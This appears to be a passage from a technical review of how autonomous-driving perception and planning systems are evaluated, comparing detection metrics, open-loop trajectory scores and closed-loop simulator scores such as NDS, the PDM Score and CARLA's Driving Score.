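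Gamerdinger and colleagues tried EPSM on 159 scenarios in which two vehicles collide. In one, the detector misses a car approaching from the left. Over 28 frames, the object safety score drops from 0.74 to 0.04 as the car gets closer, while the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93. In most scenarios, however, the ordinary scores and the safety score agreed. The experiment shows that the safety score falls when a detector misses something dangerous, as intended. But the detections came from statistical sensor models, which let the researchers control the errors, and no driving system responded to the detections. Neither Gamerdinger and colleagues nor Volk and colleagues tested whether cars with better-scoring detectors crash less.

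In March 2026, *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* proposed measuring errors in physical units. For a missed object, the score is the hardest braking that the car would need at any point while the detector is missing it. If the object isn't moving along the road, the required deceleration is

*a* = *v*²/2(*R* − *vt*)

where *v* is the car's speed, *R* the distance to the object and *t* the reaction time, which the researchers set at 0.3 seconds. For the pedestrian 20 metres ahead, this comes to 2.9 metres per second squared. If the detector is still missing her at 10 metres, it is 7.1, which is emergency braking. For a false object, the score is the speed that the car would lose by braking for it. The phantom that stayed on the tracker's list for 19 seconds would cost 7.2 metres per second, or about 26 km/h.

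Counting errors can rank systems differently from adding up the speed loss they cause. On nuScenes, a system using the tracker AB3DMOT produced fewer false cars than one called CenterPoint, 36,239 against 40,172. But its false cars lasted longer, and its total speed loss was higher, at 60,242 metres per second against 39,955. On a second dataset, Argoverse 2, CenterPoint had the higher total speed loss.

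Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the researchers' thresholds for a critical error, which supports the complaint that mAP gives most of its weight to harmless mistakes. The list of critical errors was not very reliable, since about 90% of the missed cars on it were outside the ego vehicle's path. They were included because the filter for possible collisions ignores lanes and road layout. The researchers recommend using the metrics to find failures worth examining, but not as a replacement for closed-loop testing. They have not yet checked the metrics against closed-loop tests.

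### Sixteen detectors on 36 routes

Schreier and colleagues built a modular stack in CARLA and changed only the detector. They trained eight types of lidar detector for 72 hours and saved a copy of each halfway through, which gave them 16 detectors. A tracker linked the detections over time, and a neural planner called PlanT turned them into a path. The simulator supplied the lane and traffic lights, so the system didn't have to detect them.

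The researchers ran each detector on 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres through heavy traffic in six simulated towns. They recorded the number of collisions and CARLA's Driving Score, which combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions. They calculated the detection scores from the logs of the same drives. They averaged each score over the 36 routes, so every detector contributed one data point to each comparison.

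Their version of NDS used a single distance limit of 1 metre and left out the attribute error. They calculated average precision using the stricter overlap rule, with a threshold of 70%. For the planner-centric scores, they ran the planner once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, then measured the distance between the two planned paths, either averaged over all points or at the last point only.

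The table gives the Pearson correlations without their signs. A value of 1 means the 16 points lie exactly on a straight line, and 0 means there is no linear relationship.

| Detection score | Correlation with Driving Score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| NDS | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Planned path, average displacement | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Average precision weighted by heading accuracy | 0.742 | 0.894 |
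| Planned path, final displacement | 0.703 | 0.653 |
| Average precision weighted by inverse distance | below 0.805 | 0.955 |

Part of the advantage of NDS seems to come from its matching rule. When Schreier and colleagues removed its error terms and kept only average precision with the centre-distance rule, the correlation with the Driving Score was still 0.82, slightly higher than for average precision with the overlap rule.

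Distance weighting gave the best prediction of collisions, probably because many occur when the detector misses something directly in front of the car. It was worse at predicting the Driving Score. Schreier and colleagues explain that it favours defensive systems, which complete less of their routes. A developer who chose detectors by the distance-weighted score alone might end up with a car that rarely collides but often fails to complete its route.

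The weak result for the planner-centric scores is surprising, since they are meant to reflect what the planner does with the detections. The result may be weak because the scores average over every frame, so a path that is half a metre off counts the same on an empty road as it does beside a cyclist. The test didn't include PKL, which compares probabilities instead of distances, so the result may not apply to it.

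### How much the correlations prove

Every score in the table had a correlation of at least 0.65 with both outcomes, so perception scores are informative about driving. Calculating them took about four minutes per detector, compared with three days of simulated driving on one graphics card. mAP or NDS is good enough for discarding a clearly bad detector before simulating it.

The order of the scores in the table is much less certain. With 16 independent points, the usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.852 runs from 0.62 to 0.95, and for 0.805 from 0.51 to 0.93. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because two copies of the same detector aren't fully independent. The difference between the collision figures for NDS (0.907) and average precision (0.903) has no practical meaning.

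Including the half-trained detectors also matters. Schreier and colleagues added them to get more data points and more varied behaviour, but variety by itself raises a correlation. Suppose that the correlation is *r* across detectors of all qualities, and that a developer looks only at the best ones, whose scores are spread over a fraction *k* of the original range. If the underlying relationship and the random scatter around it stay the same, the correlation becomes

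*r*′ = *rk*/√(1 − *r*² + *r*²*k*²)

A correlation of *r* = 0.9 falls to 0.57 when the spread of scores is a third as wide and to 0.38 when it is a fifth as wide. Developers nearly always face a narrow spread, because they are choosing between the current detector and a slightly improved one.

The kind of error may also change as detectors improve. A poor detector misses objects everywhere, including in the car's path, so its score and its collision record are both bad. A good detector misses few objects, and whether the car crashes depends on which ones. Pairs like detectors A and B, with the same mAP but very different consequences, are therefore more likely at the top of a leaderboard than at the bottom.

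Supplying the lane and traffic-light data probably raised the correlations too. It removed causes of bad driving unrelated to object detection, so the detector accounted for more of the variation between runs. In a complete system, a misread light or a wrong lane would cause some collisions, and the detection score wouldn't predict them.

A subtler problem is that the experiment calculated detection scores on the same drives it used to measure driving outcomes, so the driving could affect the detection scores as well as the other way round. For example, if a detector misses a van and the car gets stuck behind it, the log fills up with frames of that van. Developers normally score a detector on recordings made by a different driver, as with nuScenes, and then want to predict how a car using that detector will drive somewhere else. That prediction is harder, and the experiment didn't test it.

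Schreier and colleagues stress that they used only one planner, PlanT. Another planner may depend on different features of the detections. Apollo, for example, depended on the tracker keeping a pedestrian's history, which mAP and NDS do not measure.

Even with a perfect correlation, a regulator could only rank the detectors, not estimate how many collisions per million kilometres to expect from a car whose detector has an NDS of 0.70.

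### Evidence from emergency braking and an end-to-end planner

A second closed-loop experiment also found that NDS predicted collisions better than mAP. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *USC*, argue that a predicted box should completely cover the real object as seen from the car, and should never be farther away than the object. If the back of a truck is 20 metres ahead, a box that starts at 21 metres makes the planner treat a metre of truck as empty road, while a box that starts at 19 metres only makes the car brake a little early. NDS penalises both errors equally. The USC score multiplies the share of the object that the box covers in the camera view by a distance ratio, which is about 0.95 for the box at 21 metres and 1 for the box at 19.

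The researchers connected detectors to an automatic emergency braking function in a simulator and compared the detectors' scores with the collision rate. The correlation was 0.699 for mAP, 0.806 for NDS, 0.814 for USC averaged over classes, and 0.925 for the average of USC and NDS. USC is therefore one of the few proposed fixes that anyone has tested against collisions. But its inventors ran the test, a car that brakes for everything would do well on it, and emergency braking is a much simpler task than driving through a town.

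Four years later, in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the same group applied the idea to SparseDrive, the end-to-end planner that Guo and colleagues audited. They changed how the network learns to detect objects so that covering the side of an object nearest the car counted for more. They tried a moderate and a strong version of the change and averaged each result over ten training runs. The table includes UniAD for comparison.

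| System | NDS | Collision rate of planned paths |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 49.80% | 0.610% |
| SparseDrive, original | 52.43% | 0.111% |
| SparseDrive, moderate change | 51.68% | 0.086% |
| SparseDrive, strong change | 51.46% | 0.078% |

SparseDrive has a higher NDS than UniAD and far fewer collisions, although the two systems differ in many other ways. Among the three versions of SparseDrive, however, collisions decrease as NDS decreases. This could happen if NDS separates weak systems from strong ones but not strong systems from each other. These results only hint at that, because none of the systems actually drove, and the collisions are cases where a planned path ran into another road user in the nuScenes recordings.

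Liao and colleagues also tried to estimate real collisions from detection scores. They considered an intersection where roadside sensors help automated cars detect objects. On recorded data, the sensors raised a detection score by 7.5 points. Assuming a correlation of −0.8 between the score and collisions, they estimated that the sensors would cut collisions at the intersection from 5.48 to 2.67 a year. They used the emergency-braking simulation to guide their choice of correlation, and their starting figure of 5.48 relies on the assumption that automated cars halve the number of collisions. By the same formula, if the cars prevented 86.8% of collisions by themselves, the sensors could eliminate the rest. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are strong. A correlation measured across detectors in a simulator doesn't establish how many collisions a one-point gain would prevent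 at a real intersection.

As of December 2026, no one appears to have repeated Schreier and colleagues' experiment with camera detectors or end-to-end systems. Liao and colleagues compared camera, lidar and combined detectors on nuScenes, but only by their detection scores. Pham Cong and colleagues used camera detectors in closed loop, but to test whether the car braked as it would have with a better detector. The experiment isn't possible for an end-to-end system that doesn't output boxes, because mAP can't be calculated without them. To predict how such a system will drive, researchers have to score the trajectory it plans, as *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) does.

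## How trajectories planned on recorded drives are scored

The simplest way to score a planned trajectory is to compare it with the path the human driver took in the same recording. Papers on well-known end-to-end systems such as UniAD reported their planning results this way.

### Distance from the human driver

The usual measure is *displacement error*, the distance between where the system plans to be and where the human was at the same moment. Its average over a plan is

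ADE = (1/*n*) × Σ |*p* − *h*|

where *p* is the planned position at each time step, *h* is the human's position, and *n* is the number of steps. Final displacement error uses only the last step. Papers on nuScenes call the same distance the L2 error and usually report it one, two and three seconds ahead.

The measure counts any departure from the human driver's path as error. Suppose a road has two lanes in the same direction, 3.5 metres apart, and the human stays in the right-hand one. A plan that drifts a metre to the right and hits the kerb scores better than one that moves into the empty left lane, because it ends 1 metre from the human's position instead of 3.5.

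Displacement error misses mistakes that build up, because each recorded frame starts from the human's position again, as in any open-loop test. At 10 metres per second, a plan that points 2 degrees too far left is about a metre off after three seconds, which is the largest error the score includes for that plan. A car whose plans kept pointing 2 degrees to the left of the road would be a whole lane off after ten seconds.

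### Better scores, worse drivers

*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) compared the steering error of 45 neural networks on recorded drives with the share of trips each one completed in the CARLA simulator. The networks differed in training data, depth and other settings. Each steered from camera images while an automated expert handled the throttle and brakes. The trips took place in a town and weather that the networks had not encountered in training.

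The correlation between squared steering error and completed trips had a magnitude of only 0.39 when the recordings came from one forward-facing camera on a well-driven path. It rose to 0.54 when the recorded driver had occasionally swerved and recovered, and to 0.77 when the recordings included cameras turned 30 degrees to each side. A sideways view resembles what a car sees after it has gone off course, so it tests whether the network would steer back. These figures cover only the half of the networks with the lowest errors, which are the ones a developer would choose from. This narrower range of scores tends to lower the correlation, as it does for detectors.

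Two of the networks had similar average errors, yet one completed most of its trips and the other crashed in every trial, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. On the recordings, it made one large, brief error in a turn, which hardly affected the average. Codevilla and colleagues also checked whether the best-scoring network in a small group was the best driver. It was in 6 of 12 cases when they used squared error, and in 10 when they counted the frames in which the error exceeded a tenth of the correct steering angle.

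*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) found a negative relationship between open-loop and closed-loop scores on a larger benchmark, nuPlan, which has 1,300 hours of recorded driving and its own simulator. Planners on nuPlan receive the true positions of other road users and a detailed map, so perception errors don't affect the scores. The open-loop score combines displacement and heading errors over eight seconds. The closed-loop score combines collisions, road departures, progress, comfort and similar checks over a 15-second simulated drive. Both scores range from 0 to 100.

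| Planner | How it plans | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | Fixed rules: follow the lane and keep a distance | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Simulates 15 rule-based candidates and picks the best | 42 | 92 |
| PlanCNN | Trained network | 64 | 72 |
| Urban Driver | Trained network | 82 | 50 |
| GC-PGP | Trained network | 83 | 55 |
| PDM-Open | Trained network that receives only the lane's centreline and the car's recent motion | 86 | 54 |

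PDM-Open got the best open-loop score without any information about other vehicles. In one scene, IDM (the Intelligent Driver Model, a car-following formula more than twenty years old) took a different lane from the human driver and stayed on the road. PDM-Open took the human driver's lane, but within half a second of simulated driving it began extrapolating its own errors, and it eventually left the road.

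Changing a single setting in IDM had the same effect. When Dauner and colleagues cut its maximum acceleration from 1 to 0.1 metres per second squared, its open-loop score rose from 38 to 48 and its closed-loop score fell from 77 to 54.

*Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the nuPlan benchmark, reports the same split between trained and rule-based planners. It warns that an IDM planner may have an unfair advantage because the simulated traffic also follows IDM. Any such advantage looks small in the results of Dauner and colleagues, because IDM still scored 76 when the other vehicles repeated their recorded paths.

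The same researchers also doubled a planner's open-loop score without changing how the car drove. nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds of each plan, so the researchers had a trained network adjust only the later positions in PDM-Closed's plans. The open-loop score rose from 42 to 84, while the closed-loop score stayed at 92. An early version of this hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan challenge, which required high open-loop and closed-loop scores.

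### Planning without looking

On nuScenes, a planner could get an excellent displacement score without sensor data about its surroundings. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023), a paper from Baidu, presented a small network that received the car's past path and speed but no camera or lidar data. Its average error was about 20% lower than that of camera-based systems.

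The past path may have revealed the answer, since a human driver had produced it. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) therefore removed it in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* Their version, Ego-MLP, received only a command such as "turn left" and the car's speed, acceleration and yaw angle. Engineers call such data about the car's own motion its *ego status*. They compared Ego-MLP with two camera-based systems, UniAD and VAD, and added a check for planned paths that crossed the edge of the road.

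| Planner | Average error | Paths that hit a road user | Paths that crossed a kerb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| UniAD | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD without ego status | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| UniAD without ego status | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |

The camera-based systems matched Ego-MLP on error and collisions only when they also received ego status. The kerb check showed a difference that did not appear in the other two measures, although a car can legitimately cross some of the marked kerbs.

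The main reason is that the car is driving straight in 73.9% of nuScenes, so continuing as before is usually close to what the human did. When Li and colleagues replaced VAD's camera images with blank ones, its object detection failed completely but its plans hardly changed. When they set VAD's speed input to 100 metres per second, its plans became absurd. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) reports that setting the speed input to zero raised VAD's displacement error by more than 800%.

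On a test set made up mostly of straight driving, a system that ignores its cameras and relies on past motion can score as well as one that uses them. Cercola and colleagues later found a similar dependence in Alpamayo-1.5, so the problem isn't limited to older networks.

### The PDM Score

The NAVSIM benchmark scores a plan by estimating what would happen if the car followed it, rather than by measuring its distance from the human's path. The system receives sensor data from one recorded moment, plus up to 1.5 seconds of history, and outputs a four-second trajectory (*NAVSIM*, 2024). A program then moves a simulated car along that trajectory on a map while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The test is still open-loop because the system gets no new images during those four seconds.

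The program turns the result into a PDM Score, named after the Predictive Driver Model, the family of planners that includes PDM-Closed:

PDM Score = NC × DAC × (5 TTC + 2 C + 5 EP)/12

| Term | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| NC, no at-fault collision | Whether the car hits something through its own fault | 0 for a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist; 0.5 for a static object; otherwise 1 |
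| DAC, drivable-area compliance | Whether the car stays on the drivable surface | 0 or 1 |
| TTC, time to collision | Whether, at any point in the plan, the car would soon hit someone if it kept its speed and heading | 0 if the time falls below a set limit; otherwise 1 |
| C, comfort | Whether acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) stay within limits | 0 or 1 |
| EP, ego progress | Distance covered along the route, divided by the distance PDM-Closed could safely cover | 0 to 1 |

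Suppose a car is pulling out of a parking space ahead, and PDM-Closed finds a safe way to cover 40 metres in the four seconds. One plan slows down and covers 24 metres. A second covers all 40 but passes so close to the other car that its time to collision falls below the limit. A third also covers 40 metres but hits the car.

| Plan | NC | DAC | TTC | C | EP | PDM Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
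| Cautious | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | (5 + 2 + 3)/12 = 0.83 |
| Brisk | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | (0 + 2 + 5)/12 = 0.58 |
| Colliding | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The cautious plan and a safe lane change can both score well, even if they differ greatly from what the human driver did. But the formula penalizes cars only lightly for not moving. A car that stays at a green light for all four seconds makes no progress but passes every other check, so it scores 7/12, or 0.58, the same as the brisk plan.

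The weights of 5, 2 and 5 come from the PDM-Closed planner and the 2023 nuPlan challenge. They probably don't matter much for ranking, since equal weights would have left the top three in NAVSIM's 2024 competition unchanged.

The choice of scenes matters more. On the unfiltered recordings, a car that kept its speed and heading constant scored 79 out of 100, and the human driver scored 91. The benchmark excludes scenes in which this constant-speed policy scored above 80 and scenes in which the human scored below 80, often because of labelling errors. On the resulting test set of about 12,000 moments, the constant-speed policy scored 21, a network given only ego status 66, UniAD 83 and the human 95. The ego-status network still does surprisingly well, perhaps because its acceleration input shows when the human driver has already started braking for a hazard.

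The PDM Score's designers checked it against driving by running 151 planners in nuPlan's closed-loop simulator. It correlated better with the closed-loop results than nuPlan's displacement-based score did, both overall and within each type of planner. That comparison somewhat favours the PDM Score, which reimplements nuPlan's closed-loop score and so uses nearly the same definition of good driving. The planners also had perfect information about their surroundings, so the check didn't cover mistakes in reading camera images.

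### A second plan from a different position

A single four-second plan can't show whether a system recovers after drifting off course. NAVSIM v2 adds a second stage to test this, called pseudo-simulation (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025, *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*).

Before any system is tested, a program reconstructs each recorded scene in 3D and renders camera images from positions near where the human driver was four seconds later. The positions are spaced every half metre sideways, up to 2 metres to either side, and every 5 metres along the road. The first stage works much as before, except that other vehicles now react to the car. In the second stage, the system receives the rendered images and plans another four seconds from each position.

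The results from positions near the end of the system's first plan count most. Each has the weight

*w* = *e*^(−*d*²/2*σ*²)

where *d* is its distance from the end of that plan and *σ*² is 0.1. If the first plan ends 0.1 metres from one position and 0.4 metres from another, the weights are 0.95 and 0.45, or 68% and 32% of the total. With scores of 0.9 and 0.3 from those positions, the second stage gives 0.71. The final score is the product of the two stages, so a first-stage score of 0.8 would make it 0.57.

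NAVSIM v2 also uses an extended PDM Score, which adds checks for traffic lights, driving direction, lane keeping and more aspects of comfort. It waives a penalty when the human driver broke the same rule in the same scene. This avoids penalising a car for briefly crossing the centre line to pass an obstacle, but it may excuse bad driving when the human made the same mistake.

Cao and colleagues compared a reduced version of the score with eight-second closed-loop drives in nuPlan, using 83 planners. The Pearson correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.83 for a single stage, which corresponds to about 80% and 70% of the variance explained. The method needs about 13 plans per scene, while the closed-loop simulation needs 80.

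These figures are weak evidence about camera-based systems, because the 83 planners again had perfect information and never used the rendered images. The planners were also variants of a handful of designs, so they provide less evidence than 83 unrelated ones would. In a separate check of the images, the camera-based planner LTF scored 62.3 on real first-stage images and 61.0 on rendered versions of them. It scored only 44.2 when it started from the displaced positions. Image quality therefore explains little of the drop, at least for this planner, which performs much worse when it starts from somewhere a human driver would not have been.

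The second stage and the harder scenes make the ego-status shortcut much less effective. On the March 2026 leaderboard, the network given only ego status scored 14.1, barely above the constant-speed policy's 11.4, while the best camera-based entry scored 54.5. Cao and colleagues don't claim that the score predicts performance on real roads.

### Fifteen published methods, eight complete pairs

All of those correlations come from nuPlan, with planners that didn't need cameras. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that researchers have rarely tested the link between offline and online results outside simple settings. In May 2026, *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* used published results to test it for sensor-based systems, comparing open-loop scores with Driving Scores on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 short routes in CARLA. Of 15 methods,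 eight had both a PDM Score and a Driving Score. Another table gives displacement errors for seven methods.

The study uses Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the methods.

| Open-loop measure | Methods | Rank correlation with Driving Score |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement error | 7 | −0.36 |
| PDM Score | 8 | 0.90 |
| Progress (EP) | 8 | 0.83 |
| Drivable area (DAC) | 8 | 0.71 |
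| Time to collision (TTC) | 8 | 0.59 |
| No at-fault collision (NC) | 8 | 0.45 |

An error measure would ideally have a correlation of −1, since the method with the smallest error should drive best. Recalculating the first correlation from the seven printed pairs of numbers gives −0.14 instead of −0.36. With only seven methods, neither value can be distinguished from chance. UniAD had the smallest displacement error, at 0.73 metres, and the second-lowest Driving Score.

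The correlation of 0.90 for the PDM Score is much more encouraging, but it is based on only eight data points, and its approximate 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.98. Much of the agreement also comes from the gap between weak and strong methods. Among the five methods with the highest PDM Scores, the rank correlation is only 0.6. The methods also differ in network size, sensors and training data. Most of the Driving Scores come from a single run, although the same model's score can vary by about 5 points between runs.

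All eight methods scored between 97.8% and 99.5% on the collision term, a ceiling effect the study acknowledges, while progress ranged from 78.7% to 91.3%. With so little variation in the collision scores, their low correlation doesn't show that avoiding collisions matters less than making progress. The study also finds that multiplying just NC, DAC and EP gives the same rank correlation as the full formula, as does DAC × EP alone, but eight methods are too few to show which formula is best.

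The study's explanation for SafeDrive, the method that fell furthest in closed loop, is less convincing. SafeDrive ranked third by PDM Score, with the best results for collisions, drivable area and time to collision, but only fifth by Driving Score. The study argues that it drives too cautiously and loses points for being slow. But the study also says that these scores use a version of the Bench2Drive rules that reports slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit, so the penalty isn't part of the Driving Score. SafeDrive also made more progress on NAVSIM than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, both of which beat it in closed loop. Caution may still have lowered its score, for instance if the car got stuck in traffic, but these data don't show that.

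### When the drive outlasts the plan

*BridgeSim* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests existing systems in a new closed-loop simulator built from recorded scenes, rather than collecting published results. It divides the gap between open-loop and closed-loop results into *observational shift*, where the simulator's images look different from those the system learned from, and *objective mismatch*, where training rewarded something other than good driving over time.

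To isolate the effect of appearance, one experiment changed only the look of the images and kept the traffic situations the same. The planned paths ended up much further from the expert's. Training an additional network to convert the system's internal representation of the new images into a familiar form recovered most of the lost accuracy.

Objective mismatch was harder to remove. A system trained on recordings learns to produce a good four-second plan, but in closed loop the car follows only the start of each plan before the system replans. Many systems generate several candidate plans and use a learned score to choose among them. Zhao and colleagues compared that choice with one based on the extended PDM Score, calculated from the simulator's true state. The gap in driving performance between the two widened once the simulated drive lasted longer than the four-second plan.

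The correlation between open-loop and closed-loop scores fell at the same point. It was highest for 4-second drives and dropped sharply at 8, 12 and 16 seconds. The calculation used only about five systems, so the exact values would mean little. But the lower correlation on longer drives is consistent with the earlier experiment in *NAVSIM*, in which shortening the closed-loop drive from 15 to 4 seconds raised the correlation. Small errors have less time to build up in a short drive.

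Three camera-based systems appear both in BridgeSim's results and on the NAVSIM v2 leaderboard, and both tests draw on the same set of difficult scenes. BridgeSim's score is the average quality of the drive multiplied by the share of the route completed.

| System | NAVSIM v2 score | BridgeSim score, 8-second drive |
|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 54.5 | 42.8 |
| RAP | 39.6 | 52.1 |
| LTF | 25.1 | 50.1 |

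DrivoR ranks first in one test and last in the other. This reversal shows that a correlation of 0.89 among planners with perfect information may not hold for systems that rely on cameras. It doesn't prove that pseudo-simulation scores driving inaccurately, because BridgeSim's images come from a game engine and DrivoR may perform worse on them.

Zhao and colleagues also propose a remedy that leaves the planner unchanged. It converts the images as described above, chooses among the candidate plans with a new score, and keeps the previous plan unless a new one is better. This raised RAP's result from 52.1 to 80.9, so the system evidently had better plans available than the ones it chose. But the new score uses much the same checks as BridgeSim's and assumes an accurate map and known speeds for nearby vehicles, so part of the gain comes from optimising for the test.

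### Comparing versions of the same system

A developer usually compares versions of one system, and there open-loop results may be more reliable. According to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, a 2025 technical report from Waymo found that, within one family of models, both the error on recorded drives and the failure rate in closed loop followed a power law as the company added data and computing power. The failure rate has the form

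*η*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *K*

where *C* is the computing power used in training, and *a*, *b* and *K* are constants fitted to the results. With a negative *b*, failures fall quickly at first and then level off at *K*. A developer could fit the curve to small models and estimate how much a larger one would improve. The relationship reportedly breaks down between different architectures, where the same open-loop error can go with very different driving.

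It also may not hold for every family. Zhao and colleagues cite two other scaling studies as evidence that open-loop gains from more data don't reliably carry over to closed loop.

Training a planner to get higher open-loop scores can also make it drive worse in simulation. DiffusionDriveV2 is a version of the planner DiffusionDrive trained further with open-loop scores as the reward. It does better than the original on NAVSIM, but in BridgeSim's eight-second drives it scored 29.8 and the original scored 43.3.

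## How closed-loop simulators test and score a driver

A closed-loop simulator repeats a short cycle, usually 10 or 20 times per simulated second, until the car finishes its route or the test ends. It generates sensor readings for the car's current position, passes them to the driving system, and converts the resulting plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. It then moves the car and the other road users. Simulators differ at each of these steps, and the differences can change a system's score as much as its driving does.

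### Drawing the scene

In CARLA, designers place 3D models of roads, vans and pedestrians, and a game engine draws what the car's cameras would record. Because the whole town exists as a 3D model, the images stay consistent wherever the car goes, even if it swerves onto the pavement. But they look artificial, and the library of models is small. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) point out in *Fail2Drive* that CARLA benchmarks typically test systems on the same objects and events that appear in their training data, so a high score may reflect memorisation.

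nuPlan's simulator doesn't draw anything, because its planners receive the positions of other road users directly. This makes it cheap to run but useless for testing cameras.

HUGSIM and NVIDIA's AlpaSim rebuild recorded drives as 3D scenes. HUGSIM does this with Gaussian splatting, which represents the scene as a very large number of small, coloured, semi-transparent blobs fitted to the recorded images. The simulator can then render the street from positions the recording car never occupied. The images look much more realistic than CARLA's, although they can become blurry away from the recorded path.

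Recorded drives rarely contain the hazard a tester wants, so *Gen-NCAP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generates hazards from text prompts. One model builds a 3D object from the description, a second chooses a plausible place for it in an existing scene, and a video model repairs the frames where the object doesn't fit its background. The benchmark has 300 scenarios covering eight types of rare situation, inspired by the tests of Euro NCAP, Europe's car safety programme. The video model's repairs could also alter something the car should react to.

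*DriveE2E* recreates 15 Beijing intersections in the CARLA simulator and fills them with 800 real traffic scenes, selected from 100 hours of roadside camera video. These cameras are mounted high up and can see road users that are hidden from any one car, such as a pedestrian behind a van. The benchmark's designers also tested driving systems after deleting every road user that the ego vehicle's cameras had not captured along the original route. VAD's Driving Score rose from 62.3 to 65.9, so scenes recorded from a single car may be slightly too easy. The evidence is weak, though, because two of the other three systems gained less than a point and one did worse.

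### Turning a plan into motion

CARLA benchmarks normally pause the simulated world while the network computes. In *Hydra-NeXt* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), UniAD took 556 milliseconds to produce a plan and Hydra-NeXt took 528, on different graphics cards. A real car at 36 km/h travels more than 5 metres in that time, but the simulated car doesn't move during the pause. The score therefore doesn't account for the delays that caused so many collisions in Weng and Yun's experiment.

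Most end-to-end systems output a trajectory that a separate controller turns into steering and braking, so how the car drives also depends heavily on the controller. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, for NVIDIA's 2026 AlpaSim challenge. When they passed the network's plans straight to the simulator's controller, the car spun in 32 of 433 test scenes. The controller tracked the planned positions with no penalty for steering, so when a plan required harder braking than the brakes could provide, it steered instead.

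The researchers then added a layer of rules that sets the car's speed and keeps it a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. With the same network, the average score rose from 0.785 to 0.908 out of 1. Most of the gain came from the distance rule. Removing it raised the number of scenes with an at-fault front collision from 15 to 76.

A whole-system test should give credit for such rules, because they would also be in the car, but the score is then weak evidence of which network is better. The challenge organisers' own network scored 0.774 without these rules, which is statistically tied with the 0.785 of *Lao Siji*.

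### Moving everyone else

The simplest way to move other road users is to replay their recorded paths. DriveE2E does this partly because simulating a reaction for every road user at its crowded intersections would make large tests impractical.

Replay works badly when the car's timing differs from the human driver's. A car that stops correctly but sets off slightly later than the human did may be hit from behind by a vehicle repeating its recorded motion. A car that drives faster may meet crossing traffic that had cleared before the human arrived. Gao and colleagues knew the human's timing for 35 of their system's at-fault front collisions, and in 31 of them the car was ahead of the human, by a median of 2 seconds. Their own rules discouraged slow driving, which may explain some of the lead. The car can also miss a hazard by being early, as when it passes the van before the pedestrian behind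 it steps out in the recording. In CARLA, a designer can avoid this by scripting her to step out when the car reaches a certain point.

Rule-based traffic reacts to the ego vehicle. A vehicle that follows the Intelligent Driver Model, for example, slows down when the ego vehicle pulls in ahead. But it follows its formula exactly, so it won't brake late or misjudge a gap unless a designer adds that behaviour.

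Networks trained on real traffic could in principle make such mistakes realistically. *DriveE2E* rejects these networks for now because they often imitate recorded trajectories instead of responding to what each driver could have seen. There is also no good criterion for deciding whether the networks' reactions are realistic.

Programs that generate adversarial traffic, such as KING and AdvSim (both cited in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, 2026), adjust the paths of other road users to find ones that make the driving system crash. This finds weaknesses efficiently, but the results don't show how often such situations occur in ordinary traffic. The search also has to exclude crashes that no driver could have avoided.

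### The Driving Score

CARLA's main score is the Driving Score:

Driving Score = (1/*n*) × Σ (*RC* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × …)

where *n* is the number of routes, *RC* is the percentage of a route that the car completed, and each *p* is the penalty factor for one infraction on that route. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* lists factors of 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light.

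A car that finishes its route but hits a vehicle and runs a red light scores 100 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42, while a car that drives 60% of the route without an infraction and then stops for good scores 60.

This order is reasonable for safety, since a stationary car is usually less dangerous than one that hits things. But the score doesn't depend on where the car stopped, even if that was the middle of a junction. It also doesn't depend on how serious a collision was, so touching another car at 5 km/h carries the same penalty as crashing into it at 50 km/h. If the first car had hit the vehicle but stopped at the red light, it would also have scored 60, so the formula penalizes a collision and an unfinished trip equally.

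On long routes, a poor driver can even gain by giving up. Suppose a car hits a vehicle once per kilometre on average, at random, and continues each time. Each collision removes 40% of the score, so if the car stops after *x* kilometres of a route that is *L* kilometres long, its expected score is

100 × (*x*/*L*) × *e*^(−0.4*x*)

The car's expected score is highest if it stops after 2.5 kilometres. On a 10-kilometre route, it would score about 9 by stopping there and about 2 by finishing. The incentive to stop early disappears on routes of a few hundred metres, where finishing gives this car the higher expected score.

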